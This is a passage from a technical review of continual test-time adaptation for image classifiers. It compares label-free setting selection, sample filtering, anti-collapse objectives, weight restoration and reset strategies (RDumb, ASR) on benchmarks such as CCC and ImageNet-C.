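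Cygert and colleagues tested how well an operator could choose without test labels. They ran each method with at least eight combinations of settings and compared several selection rules:

- accuracy on labelled source images after adaptation
- accuracy on a different shifted dataset
- the lowest entropy on the test stream
- the most consistent predictions across altered copies of each image
- the densest clusters of features with similar predictions

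The table shows the accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C of the settings that each rule selected. The frozen model scored 18.0%.

| Selection rule | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Accuracy on another dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Consistency | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Dense clusters | 28.0 | 19.3 | 31.8 | 23.4 |
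| 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

A quantity that a method optimises is a poor test of whether the method has worked. Tent and EATA both minimise entropy, and choosing the model with the lowest entropy selects a collapsed one. Choosing by consistency fails in the same way for AdaContrast, which trains for consistency.

The ranking of the methods also changes when settings are chosen without test labels. With settings tuned on all the test labels, EATA beat Tent by nearly five points on ImageNet-C. Across the study's five datasets, Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five label-free rules. Published comparisons that tune on test labels therefore favour methods that do well at their best settings, and may also favour methods with more settings to tune. MEMO varied least, since it adapts to one image at a time and then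 returns to the source weights, but it is about ten times slower than the others.

Good settings are harder to choose for longer streams. On CIFAR-100-C, taking Tent's settings from another dataset gave 59.6% accuracy after one pass, close to the best possible 60.2%. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, the same rule gave 28.7%, while the best settings gave 60.4%. The cluster rule, which had chosen well for AdaContrast on one pass, gave 7.4% on the longer ImageNet-R stream. Source accuracy was the only rule without test labels that clearly separated working settings from collapsed ones, but it usually missed the best settings. It also requires labelled source images, which the operator may not have.

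Kim, Sun and colleagues studied another label-free signal, the agreement between different models' predictions, in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. On many shifts, models' accuracy on shifted data follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, and so does the agreement between pairs of models. An operator can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate accuracy. The relation breaks down for some shifts, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, but Kim and colleagues report that adaptation strengthens it. For long streams, the relation would still need to be tested on collapsed models, because two models that predict "pedestrian" for every input agree perfectly.

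A few labels help more than any label-free rule. With 100 labelled test images, Cygert and colleagues usually came within one point of the best settings, although EATA on ImageNet-C was nearly four points short. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection*, Li et al. (2024) have people label images during adaptation and use model selection to choose the settings. They report that, on five datasets, this always avoided the worst settings for the methods they tested. A vehicle operator would have to keep collecting labels as conditions change, because 100 labelled images from a foggy morning are a poor guide to the right learning rate at night.

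## Filtering samples and holding parameters near the original model

EATA did best on CCC among the 2023 methods without full resets. It learns from only some of the images and penalises changes to important weights. Most other remedies for collapse develop one of these two ideas, while a few newer methods change the quantity that adaptation minimises.

### Choosing which images to learn from

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, after an experiment with Tent. They sorted ImageNet-C images by entropy, adapted a ResNet-50 to either the low-entropy or the high-entropy end, and measured accuracy on all the images. Adapting to the low-entropy images helped more, and adding images with very high entropy lowered accuracy. They suggest that uncertain predictions produce biased, unreliable gradients.

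EATA therefore learns from an image only if the entropy H of its prediction is below

E₀ = 0.4 × ln C

where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes the threshold is about 2.76, the entropy of an even split over 16 classes. Each accepted image gets the weight exp(E₀ − H), which is 1 at the threshold and about 16 at full confidence. The table applies the test to some predictions over 1,000 classes.

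| Prediction | Entropy | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.13 | accepted | 14.0 |
| 90% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 1.02 | accepted | 5.7 |
| 60% on one class, 40% on another | 0.67 | accepted | 8.1 |
| 60% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 3.44 | rejected | – |
| Even split over 20 classes | 3.00 | rejected | – |

If the vehicle's classifier is 90% sure that a cyclist is a pedestrian, the image passes the filter and counts nearly six times as much as an image at the threshold. A 60% prediction passes if the remaining probability is all on one other class, but fails if that probability is spread thinly over the other classes.

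EATA's second test compares each prediction p with m, a running average of the predictions on the images it has learned from:

p·m / (‖p‖ ‖m‖)

On ImageNet, EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average of earlier predictions is 0.05 or more. When that average is even over the 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.03, so the image passes. The similarity reaches the limit if the predicted class's share of the average rises from 0.10% to 0.16%. Niu and colleagues added this test to avoid computing nearly identical gradients. It should also slow class collapse, because EATA stops learning from a class that the model has predicted too often.

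On Gaussian noise at the highest severity, Tent had an error of 71.6% and learned from all 50,000 images. The entropy test lowered the error to 65.7% and the number of images to 26,694. Adding the similarity test lowered them further, to 65.0% and 19,121.

Many misclassified images also pass the filter. An error of 65.7% means that only about 17,150 predictions were correct, so even if all of them passed the entropy test, at least 36% of the accepted images must have been misclassified. Some of these may still have been useful, since Tent improved a model even when it adapted only to misclassified images. The benefit of filtering therefore can't come only from removing wrong pseudo-labels.

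The threshold is hard to set. On one noise corruption, Niu and colleagues got the best results between 0.4 and 0.5 times ln C. A lower threshold left too few samples to learn from, and a higher one admitted samples that produced harmful gradients. EATA failed on CCC with a threshold of 0.7 times ln C, which is high enough to admit a prediction split evenly over 125 classes. Press and colleagues found that lowering the threshold below 0.4 times ln C didn't improve EATA on CCC.

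A fixed threshold also becomes less strict during adaptation, because minimising entropy makes predictions more confident and so more of them pass, right or wrong. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) kept various proportions of the lowest-entropy images while Tent adapted to ImageNet-C snow, but accuracy still rose briefly and then collapsed. ETA, which uses both of EATA's tests, also collapsed on CCC-Medium in the 2023 experiments.

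### Flat regions and balanced samples

SAR filters by entropy for a slightly different reason. Its designers wanted to exclude images with large gradients but, as Niu and colleagues explain in their 2025 extension, filtering on gradient size directly is infeasible. They used entropy as a substitute, which lets some large gradients through. To limit the damage from these, SAR looks for weights at which a small change can't raise the entropy much:

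minimise over θ: max H(θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here θ is the adapted weights, ε is a change to them, and ρ is the size of the largest change considered. SAR first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which entropy rises fastest. It then computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights. If two settings of the weights both have an entropy of 0.5, but a change of size ρ can raise it to 0.6 in one case and 1.5 in the other, SAR favours the setting that reaches only 0.6.

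The extra gradient roughly doubles the running time. Chen and colleagues measured 382 seconds for SAR and 193 for Tent on 50,000 images. A flat region also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a model gives every image the same fully confident answer, small changes to its weights hardly affect the entropy, so this collapsed model also lies in a very flat region.

SAR's results vary accordingly. On CCC with a ResNet-50, Lim and colleagues measured accuracies of 37.9% on Easy, 22.3% on Medium and 2.0% on Hard. These are higher than the frozen model's accuracies but lower than the 2023 figures for recomputed batch statistics. When Zhang and colleagues ran SAR on a vision transformer through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, accuracy fell to 26.5% on the ninth and 0.1% on the tenth, and never recovered. Han and colleagues used the same order of corruptions and saw no collapse. SAR's average error in their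 study was 45.2%, compared with 55.8% for the frozen model. The frozen models in the two studies had different accuracies, so they probably started from different weights.

*SoTTA* (2023) combines a similar sharpness-aware step with a stricter choice of images. It selects images with high-confidence predictions and balances them across the predicted classes to protect the model from inputs that belong to no known class, such as the horse in front of the delivery vehicle. SoTTA outperformed earlier methods in four tests with such inputs. The protection is partial, as with the class-balanced memories described earlier. The paper lists class-ordered streams and changing conditions as open problems, and continual adaptation on a road involves both.

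### Objectives that make collapse harder

Chen and colleagues object that filtering removes some gradients but leaves the objective unchanged. A model that gives every image the same confident answer still minimises the entropy of whichever images pass the filter. COME, ZeroSiam and ranked entropy minimisation therefore change the objective.

COME adds a "don't know" option to the prediction. From the logits zₖ of K classes, it computes

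S = Σₖ exp(zₖ)

bₖ = (exp(zₖ) − 1) / S

u = K / S

Here bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the overall uncertainty. They add up to one, and COME minimises the entropy of the whole list:

−Σₖ bₖ log bₖ − u log u

Suppose the vehicle's two-class model gives logits of 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cyclist". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and u is 0.20. With logits of 4 and 3, the probabilities are the same but u falls to 0.03. COME treats the second prediction as better supported because its exponentiated logits have a larger sum.

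Minimising the new entropy would usually increase belief in the top class, because that class tends to start with much more belief than u, the belief assigned to "don't know". The model could also lower the entropy by moving all its belief to "don't know". COME therefore tries to keep u close to the source model's value. Since u depends on the length of the logit vector, COME removes the part of the gradient that would change this length. This blocks logit inflation, one of the two shortcuts that Chen and colleagues identified.

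Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on ImageNet-C. Tent averaged 52.8%, compared with 52.7% after adding only the uncertainty term, 60.9% after only blocking the change in length, and 61.2% with both. Blocking the change in length accounted for nearly all of the average gain, but on the worst corruption it scored 25.5% alone and 51.7% when combined with the uncertainty term.

They also derive an upper limit on the model's confidence in its top class:

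p ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / (u₀ − δ)))

where u₀ is the source model's uncertainty and δ is the change allowed. The limit is lower for uncertain images, as intended, but it is too loose to matter. Since u₀ can't exceed one, the limit is always above 0.999 for ten classes. For 1,000 classes it is practically equal to one.

In one pass through the 15 corruptions without resets, COME raised SAR's accuracy on a vision transformer from 30.4% to 65.1% and Tent's from 59.8% to 63.2%. But when Lim and colleagues added COME to ETA on a ResNet-50, accuracy on CCC-Easy fell from 43.2% to 6.3%. Adding it to ROID reduced accuracy from 49.9% to 0.1%, which is chance level. Adding it to EATA, which penalizes weight changes, reduced accuracy by only three points.

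Stream length can't fully explain the difference, because COME also lowered EATA's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.1% on CIN-C, which is no longer than the stream in COME's own test. The choice of network may matter more. COME doesn't prevent the other shortcut, since the logits of all images can turn towards one dominant class without getting any longer.

ZeroSiam targets both shortcuts. The network computes the features of an image once and uses them in two ways. The last layer turns them directly into a prediction p, which the application uses. A small extra linear layer also transforms the features before the same last layer turns them into a second prediction, q. The loss is

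H(q) + D(q, p)

where D is a measure of how much q and p differ, and the program treats p as fixed when it computes the gradient. The extra layer initially leaves the features unchanged, so at first the rest of the network receives the same update as in Tent.

A simple layer can easily learn to favour one class. If it does, q moves away from p, D increases, and the loss penalises further movement in that direction. Chen and colleagues found that the extra layer changed faster and further on streams with more unbalanced classes, where it is most likely to learn this shortcut. A vision transformer reached 47.3% accuracy with Tent. Even a fixed, random extra layer raised this to 60.7%, and the learned layer raised it to 64.1%.

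Chen and colleagues argue that this design rules out collapse, and they prove under certain assumptions that the entropy of q stays above a positive minimum. But the loss still allows collapse. If p and q both put all their probability on the same class for every image, H and D are both zero, their lowest possible value, so the protection has to come from the path the updates take.

The next table gives accuracy (%) averaged over five networks. In the first test, 750,000 images with a mix of 15 corruptions arrived in one stream. In the second, the methods adapted one image at a time, using only images that the frozen model had misclassified. Chen and colleagues then measured accuracy on all the images.

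| Method | Mixed corruptions | Adapted to misclassified images only |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| SAR | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| EATA | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| COME | 34.4 | 33.6 |
| ZeroSiam | 44.2 | 52.0 |

The second test is especially difficult for filtering methods because every pseudo-label is wrong at the start, so any samples the filter keeps then have wrong labels. ZeroSiam has a large lead on that test, but it leads EATA by only 1.3 points on the mixed stream. The mixed stream is also a tenth as long as a CCC run, which is too short to show whether ZeroSiam would remain stable on CCC.

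Han and colleagues approach the problem by hiding parts of the image. Their ranked entropy minimisation uses the attention scores of a vision transformer to find the patches most likely to contain the object, then masks a growing share of them. The masked versions are harder to classify, so they should have higher entropy. One part of the loss trains the prediction for a more heavily masked version to match the prediction for a less masked one. This lowers entropy indirectly. The other part keeps the entropies in the expected order:

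max(0, Hₗ − Hₘ + margin)

Hₗ is the entropy for the less masked version and Hₘ is the entropy for the more masked one. If Hₘ exceeds Hₗ by at least the margin, this term is zero and doesn't make the model more confident.

A model that ignores its input has the same entropy for both versions of the input, so the ranking loss stays at the margin and collapse no longer brings the total loss to zero. But a model that has already collapsed to full confidence still gets no useful gradient from either part of the loss, so the method can discourage collapse but not reverse it.

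On one pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions, ranked entropy minimisation had an average error of 39.2%, compared with 55.8% for the frozen model and 35.7% for supervised adaptation. It therefore achieved most of the improvement that labels would have brought. On the longer CCC streams, it beat the frozen transformer on Easy and Medium but not on Hard (see the previous section).

### Pulling the weights back

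The other main approach is to limit how far the weights can move from their source values. EATA does this with the penalty from the previous section, β Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,source)², where Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. To estimate Fᵢ, Niu and colleagues had the source model label unshifted images, then averaged the squared gradients of the cross-entropy on these pseudo-labels. They used 2,000 images and found that 300 were enough for stable results.

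EATA was designed to stop the model from forgetting how to classify ordinary images, which matters when, for example, a delivery vehicle drives out of fog. When Tent adapted a model continually to ImageNet-C, accuracy on both corrupted and clean images dropped quickly towards zero after the first three corruptions. With EATA, accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level.

A gradient step on the penalty reduces a weight's displacement from its source value by the fraction 2αβFᵢ, where α is the learning rate and Fᵢ is the weight's importance. At the ImageNet settings, α = 0.00025 and β = 2000, the fraction equals Fᵢ, so a weight with an importance of 0.01 loses 1% of its displacement per step. The penalty does not restrain weights with zero importance. Under a constant entropy gradient g, a weight stops at a distance of g/(2βFᵢ) from its source value, so doubling β should halve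 the drift.

In practice, a larger β can lower accuracy. The table shows the accuracy that Press and colleagues measured for EATA with a vision transformer on CCC-Medium.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 42.0% |
| EATA, β = 2000 | 38.5% |
| EATA, β = 3000 | 27.8% |
| EATA, β = 4000 | 16.5% |

If a stronger penalty had held the weights closer to the source, accuracy should have approached 42.0%. The updates may have overshot instead. When 2αβFᵢ exceeds two, a plain gradient step moves the weight past its source value and leaves it further away than before. At the learning rate above, doubling β halves the importance Fᵢ above which this happens, from two to one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that an operator can't make EATA safer just by raising β.

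At each step, CoTTA restores a randomly chosen 0.1% of its weights to their source values. The chance that a given weight has not been restored after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. On a CCC stream of 117,000 steps, CoTTA restores each weight about 117 times on average.

ROID blends a little of the source model into all the weights at every step. If the source model's share is 1%, an update from n steps ago has shrunk to 0.99ⁿ of its original size. The table compares the two forms of restoration when every update moves a weight in the same direction.

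| Restoration per step | Update left after 100 steps, on average | After 1,000 steps | Average drift in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of weights set to source values | 90% | 37% | about 1,000 updates |
| 1% of the source model blended in | 37% | 0.004% | about 100 updates |

In both cases the average drift is limited, but the limit may still be too large to prevent collapse. CoTTA fell well below the frozen model even on CCC-Easy, probably because a restored weight goes back into a network in which most other weights are still adapted, and the next update trains it on pseudo-labels from a teacher that has drifted in the same way. The resulting mixture of old and new weights is also untested. PETAL, a relative of CoTTA, uses Fisher information to decide which weights to restore, but it also fell below the frozen model on CCC with its usual EMA teacher.

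PeTTA pulls the model's parameters toward the source model more strongly as they diverge from it. This kept its accuracy stable on the repeated sequence of four hard corruptions that Lim and colleagues used, at 11.9% on the first visit and 12.4% on the last. But EATA's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 36.4% on the same stream and ROID's from 35.3% to 38.0%, so the pull that kept PeTTA stable also prevented most of the available improvement.

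ROID did best of these restoration methods on CCC, but its accuracy depends on how long each corruption lasts. In one set of CCC-Hard runs, its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 16.5% when Lim and colleagues varied these durations. CMF's collapse on CCC-Hard suggests that the source copy used for restoration should stay fixed, which agrees with the earlier results for fixed teachers.

### A separate model for each condition

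*ReservoirTTA* keeps several adapted models, each for a different type of input. It groups incoming images by style features, uses the groups to detect new conditions, and sends each image to the matching model. For the delivery vehicle, one model might handle fog and another night driving. Mistakes made in fog can't damage the weights used at night, and the fog model is still available when fog returns.

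It can work on top of other methods. Lim and colleagues measured these accuracies (%) with a ResNet-50 on CCC-Easy / Medium / Hard:

| Method | Alone | With ReservoirTTA |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 / 19.0 / 0.3 | 48.9 / 42.0 / 1.2 |
| EATA | 49.5 / 39.2 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 42.0 / 7.6 |
| ROID | 49.9 / 40.5 / 12.5 | 50.9 / 40.9 / 13.7 |

ETA's 23-point gain on CCC-Medium suggests that interference between conditions causes much of its decline there. On CCC-Hard, ETA still ended slightly below the frozen model's 1.3%. Separating the conditions doesn't correct wrong pseudo-labels within a condition, so each model can still collapse on its own.

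The paper also analyzes theoretically what bounds the variance of the parameters and prevents collapse. A bound on variance limits how widely the weights scatter, but it doesn't ensure that they scatter around values that give correct predictions. ETA's result on CCC-Hard shows that the safeguard can fail in practice.

### Why nearby weights can give different predictions

Penalties and restoration limit changes in the weights, not the changes in predictions that an operator needs to limit. Weight changes of the same size can affect predictions very differently, depending on their direction.

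Take again the simplest case, in which a normalisation layer feeds straight into the last layer. Suppose that it has 2,048 features, and that for each one the last layer's weights for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" differ by 0.05. Adaptation then changes every shift β in the normalisation layer by 0.02. If the signs of these changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the difference between the two logits typically changes by about

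√2048 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

If every change has the sign that favours "pedestrian", the effects add up:

2048 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 2.0

The adapted weights are equally far from the source weights in both cases. In the first, the model's probability that a cyclist is a pedestrian rises only from 0.30 to about 0.31. In the second, it rises to about 0.77, and the model misclassifies the cyclist. The second shift makes the model more likely to predict "pedestrian" for every image. Entropy minimisation can favour this kind of coordinated change, as in the earlier example with two images.

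EATA's penalty is also the same in both cases, because it squares each weight's change separately and so loses the sign. The importance values describe how small changes from the source weights affect the model on the images used to estimate those values, so a weight that hardly affects clear photographs may matter a great deal in fog.

In a deep network, changing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer. If each of 50 layers can enlarge a difference by up to 20%, the difference can grow by a factor of up to 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Multiplying the layers' factors this way gives a guaranteed limit on how much the predictions can change, but that limit would usually be too large to be useful.

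The ResNet-50 run described earlier is direct evidence of the problem, since its accuracy collapsed well before its weights had visibly grown. A tighter limit on the weights might have prevented the collapse, but it would also have restricted useful adaptation. The source model's accuracy on CCC-Hard is only about 1.5%, so a model held very close to it would remain about as inaccurate. To limit the change in predictions directly, an operator would have to run the source model on the same images and compare its outputs with the adapted model's. This comparison needs no labels, but it doesn't show which model is right when they disagree.

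## Resetting the model

The methods in the previous section leave some accumulated updates in the weights. A full reset removes them all by setting every adapted weight back to its source value at once. Press and colleagues tested the simplest version on CCC and named it RDumb.

### Resetting on a fixed schedule

RDumb adapts the model with ETA's loss, which skips uncertain and repetitive images, and resets it to the source weights every 1,000 steps. At a batch size of 64, that is every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC run. RDumb has no penalty on weight changes, no teacher model and no test of whether the model has gone wrong.

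Resetting works because ETA gains accuracy quickly and loses it slowly. Press and colleagues adapted fresh models to four corruptions held out from the main tests. Accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, roughly 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the model therefore spends about a fifth of its time regaining accuracy and the rest near its peak.

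To choose the reset interval, they joined the four held-out corruptions at the highest severity in every possible order and repeated each sequence up to 750,000 images.

| Steps between resets | Images between resets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8,000 | 42.1% |
| 250 | 16,000 | 44.4% |
| 500 | 32,000 | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 46.7% |
| 1,500 | 96,000 | 46.5% |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 46.4% |

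A reset interval of 125 steps is too short for ETA to reach its peak. Doubling the interval from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the choice hardly matters in that range. The study didn't include longer intervals, though, and ETA without any resets averaged 1.1% on CCC-Medium.

RDumb's accuracy on CCC was 49.3% on Easy, 38.9% on Medium and 9.6% on Hard. EATA, which uses a penalty instead of resets, was 0.9 to 3.5 points less accurate. Press and colleagues argue that a penalty slows adaptation because the model has to minimise two losses at once. RDumb also tolerates a poor choice of entropy threshold better than EATA does. With the threshold at 70% of the maximum entropy, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance, but RDumb's did not.

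Lim and colleagues later added the same schedule to other methods. On CCC-Hard, the schedule raised CMF's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from 0.9% to 15.0%. For ROID with a vision transformer, it raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 25.7% and cut the spread across runs from 8.2 points to 1.4, probably by keeping some runs from collapsing. On Easy and Medium, where neither method had collapsed, the resets lowered accuracy by less than one point.

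The best reset interval depends on how fast conditions change. On CCC-Medium, 64,000 images cover nearly two transitions between corruptions at the fastest speed but only about 40% of one at the slowest. A vehicle's designers can't know in advance how long fog will last, so several methods reset the model when a measured signal crosses a threshold instead of at fixed intervals.

### Resetting on a signal

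SAR, which filters images by entropy and looks for flat regions, also restores saved weights when a moving average of the entropy falls below 0.2, according to Hwang and colleagues. With 1,000 classes, an entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for one class if the rest is spread evenly. A model that gave every image a 90% probability of "pedestrian" would have an entropy of about 1.02, which is too high to trigger a reset.

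Hwang and colleagues tested the rule on class-ordered ImageNet-C images, one at a time, with a group-normalised ResNet-50. On elastic distortion, SAR started from the source weights and scored only 13.9%, but the rule never triggered a recovery. When SAR carried its updates through all 15 corruptions, accuracy averaged 21.6%, even though the rule triggered about 9,000 recoveries per run. These achieved little because SAR restored the weights it had at the start of the current corruption, and earlier corruptions had already damaged those weights.

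They then replaced SAR's rule with OriTTA's class-share test, which uses one stored image for each of the K classes. The first set is synthetic, made from the source model, and confident images from the stream gradually replace it. At intervals, the current model classifies the stored images again, and the test computes

share = (1/K) × largest number of stored images assigned to any one class

A healthy model's share is near 1/K regardless of the order of the images in the stream. If the share exceeds 0.25, the program restores the source weights. With this test and no change to its loss, SAR reset three times per run and averaged 38.5%.

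In the same experiment, EATA reached 28.6% with a reset every 64,000 images, or 11 resets in total. The losses differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of reset. With one image per batch, EATA can also make up to 64,000 updates between resets, compared with 1,000 in the original RDumb.

The class-share test catches only severe class collapse. If a model with 1,000 classes divided its predictions evenly among five of them, the largest class's share would be 0.2, too low to trigger a reset. If the model instead labeled every pedestrian a cyclist, the cyclist share would rise only from 0.001 to 0.002.

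Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, looks for sudden changes instead of a fixed level. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and resets the model when

|H − μ| / σ > k

If the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and k is 2.5, an entropy above 2.5 or below 1.5 triggers a reset. A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current probabilities p are from reference probabilities q based on earlier predictions:

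D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

On nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images each, RDumb averaged 41.6%, the entropy test 44.2% and the KL test 43.8%. The entropy test beat RDumb by 5.7 points at the fastest rate of change but by only 0.5 at the slowest. Mishra also tried soft resets, which blend the source weights with the adapted ones. These averaged 41.7% with either test, no better than RDumb's fixed schedule.

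The threshold needs to be chosen with some care, since accuracy was 43.5% with k = 2, 44.2% with k = 2.5 and 42.8% with k = 3. A slow collapse could also go undetected, because the running mean would fall along with the entropy. The streams were less than a seventh as long as a full CCC run, so they give little evidence of whether this happens.

A reset can also follow a change in the images themselves. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, run a separate copy of the source model that never adapts. For each batch, the program reads the mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ of every feature in the copy's last block of layers. It compares them with running values μ and σ, treating both as bell-shaped distributions:

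D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − ½

Suppose a feature has a running mean of 0, and all standard deviations are 1. If another batch from the same conditions has a mean of 0.1, D is 0.005. If fog moves the mean to 2, D is 2. The running values then shift towards the new batches, so D falls and the change shows up as a peak. The program resets the adapting model when D, averaged over features and layers and rescaled, is more than 15 standard deviations above its recent level.

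The next table gives Tent's error (%) on one pass through 15 corruptions and on Office-Home (art, clip art, product pictures and photographs) with the conditions repeated ten times. For the last column, the experimenters signaled each change in conditions to the program.

| Dataset | Tent, no resets | Detected changes | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.4 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 69.5 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
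| Office-Home | 66.4 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

Detection therefore worked almost as well as knowing the true boundaries. A collapsing model can't distort this signal, because it comes from a copy that doesn't adapt. But these datasets switch abruptly from one condition to the next. During a gradual change such as dawn, the running values might follow the light closely enough that no peak appears. The class mix also affects the statistics, so driving from a motorway into a town could look like a change of weather. Detection would also miss a collapse during one long spell of fog, because the conditions don't change.

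### Resetting part of the network

Lim and colleagues object that a full reset discards useful updates along with harmful ones. Their Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR) uses the model's predictions to decide when to reset and how many layers to include.

The first step is to average the logits of all the images in a batch and apply softmax, which gives one probability p̂ᵢ per class. The prediction concentration is then

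Cₜ = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ log p̂ᵢ

This is the negative entropy, so a higher value means more concentrated predictions. Averaging the logits before the softmax gives confident predictions more influence. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 0.69%.

ASR compares the concentration with its own running average,

C̄ₜ = μ C̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) Cₜ

and resets as soon as Cₜ > C̄ₜ₋₁. The average starts at a deliberately high value, and returns to it after every reset, so that the model has time to adapt before another reset is possible. As the average comes down, even an ordinary fluctuation can exceed it, so the rule probably works partly as a timer.

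The proportion of layers to reset depends on the size of the excess:

rₜ = r₀ + λ (Cₜ − C̄ₜ₋₁)

with a maximum of one. Here r₀ is the smallest proportion and λ sets how fast it grows. ASR counts layers from the output end, because earlier research had found that wrong labels damage the last layers first.

For example, suppose the vehicle's two-class model gives an averaged prediction of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist". The concentration is −0.325. If the running average is −0.5, the concentration exceeds it by 0.175, which triggers a reset. With illustrative values of r₀ = 0.2 and λ = 2, the proportion of layers reset is 0.55, so the last eight layers of a 15-layer network return to their source values.

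ASR also adds a penalty that pulls important weights towards an average of the weights from earlier adaptation, to recover some of what the reset erased. The penalty is stronger when the source and adapted models disagree on more of the images.

ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard was 22.2% with ASR, 15.4% with RDumb's reset schedule and 12.5% with no resets. The paper's reported 44% gain over RDumb is relative. The absolute gain is 6.8 points, and the model still misclassifies 78% of the images. ASR led RDumb by 1.7 points on CCC-Easy and 2.8 points on CCC-Medium. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on 5% of a held-out CCC-Hard stream and used them for every dataset, so the method may suit that benchmark particularly well. ROID took 0.200 seconds per batch with ASR and 0.125 seconds with a fixed schedule.

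They also removed parts of ASR one at a time. The table gives accuracy (%) on one run per difficulty level.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 49.7 | 40.2 | 11.8 |
| Fixed interval in place of the concentration test | 49.8 | 40.6 | 17.2 |
| All layers reset each time | 49.8 | 40.4 | 16.0 |
| No penalty to recover earlier weights | 51.0 | 42.2 | 20.2 |
| Complete ASR | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 |

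The timing of the resets and the choice of layers matter most. However, the fixed interval in this test was 20,000 steps, 20 times as long as RDumb's. A better interval might have narrowed the gap.

In the test of varying durations from the previous section, Lim and colleagues drew each duration at random from 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 batches. These are accuracies (%) on CCC-Hard:

| Method | Regular durations | Random durations |
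|---|---|---|
| ROID | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 steps | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| ROID with ASR | 21.2 | 21.6 |

With random durations, the fixed schedule did slightly worse than no resets, while ASR still beat ROID alone by five points. This supports timing resets by a signal, at least when the shifts are hard.

A signal based on predictions can give false alarms, because a batch containing only pedestrians also produces concentrated predictions. To see how much this matters, Lim and colleagues also checked the model on a separate batch with balanced classes and required a minimum concentration there too. Lowering this minimum let through more false alarms, and accuracy improved. Their explanation is that a skewed batch produces biased updates, so interrupting them helps even if the model has not begun to collapse. The evidence comes from one method on one ordering of the CIN-C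 corruptions.

### What a reset guarantees

A full reset every T steps limits how long errors can build up. With plain gradient steps, learning rate α and no gradient longer than G, the weights can never be further from their source values than

αTG

For α = 0.00025 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.25G, however long the stream lasts. Without resets, it keeps growing as the stream continues. As explained in the previous section, though, a bound on the weights only loosely limits the predictions.

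More usefully, the model's behaviour after each reset depends only on the source weights and the data it has seen since. Months of operation become a series of separate runs of at most 1,000 steps. A developer can carry out runs of that length before release, but still has to guess which conditions to include.

A reset limits how long an error can survive only if it restores everything that carries information forward, including the optimiser's momentum, any teacher, and any stored images or running averages. SAR's recovery rule doesn't meet this requirement, because it returns to weights that may already be damaged. ASR doesn't meet it either, because it leaves some adapted layers in place and pulls the others towards earlier adapted weights. ASR is more accurate on CCC, but it sets no firm limit on how long an error can survive. Methods that reset only in response to a signal also have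 no limit if the signal fails, although an operator could add a maximum interval between resets.

Even a full reset doesn't limit the error between resets. In the fog test by Hwang and colleagues, DeYO's accuracy fell below 5% in 66 of 100 runs of 50,000 images each, so resetting every 64,000 images would have been too late for those runs. If the vehicle's camera supplied ten images a second, that interval would last an hour and 47 minutes, and the model could be wrong for most of it.

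The source model may also perform poorly on the current data. On CCC-Hard, a reset returns the ResNet-50 to weights that classify 1.5% of images correctly. Resets do not ensure that the adapted model does better than the frozen one on average. Press and colleagues tested RDumb with nine networks. It beat the frozen model with all nine on CCC-Medium, but on CCC-Hard it scored 8.0% with a Swin transformer, while the frozen version scored 9.3%.

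### The drop after a reset

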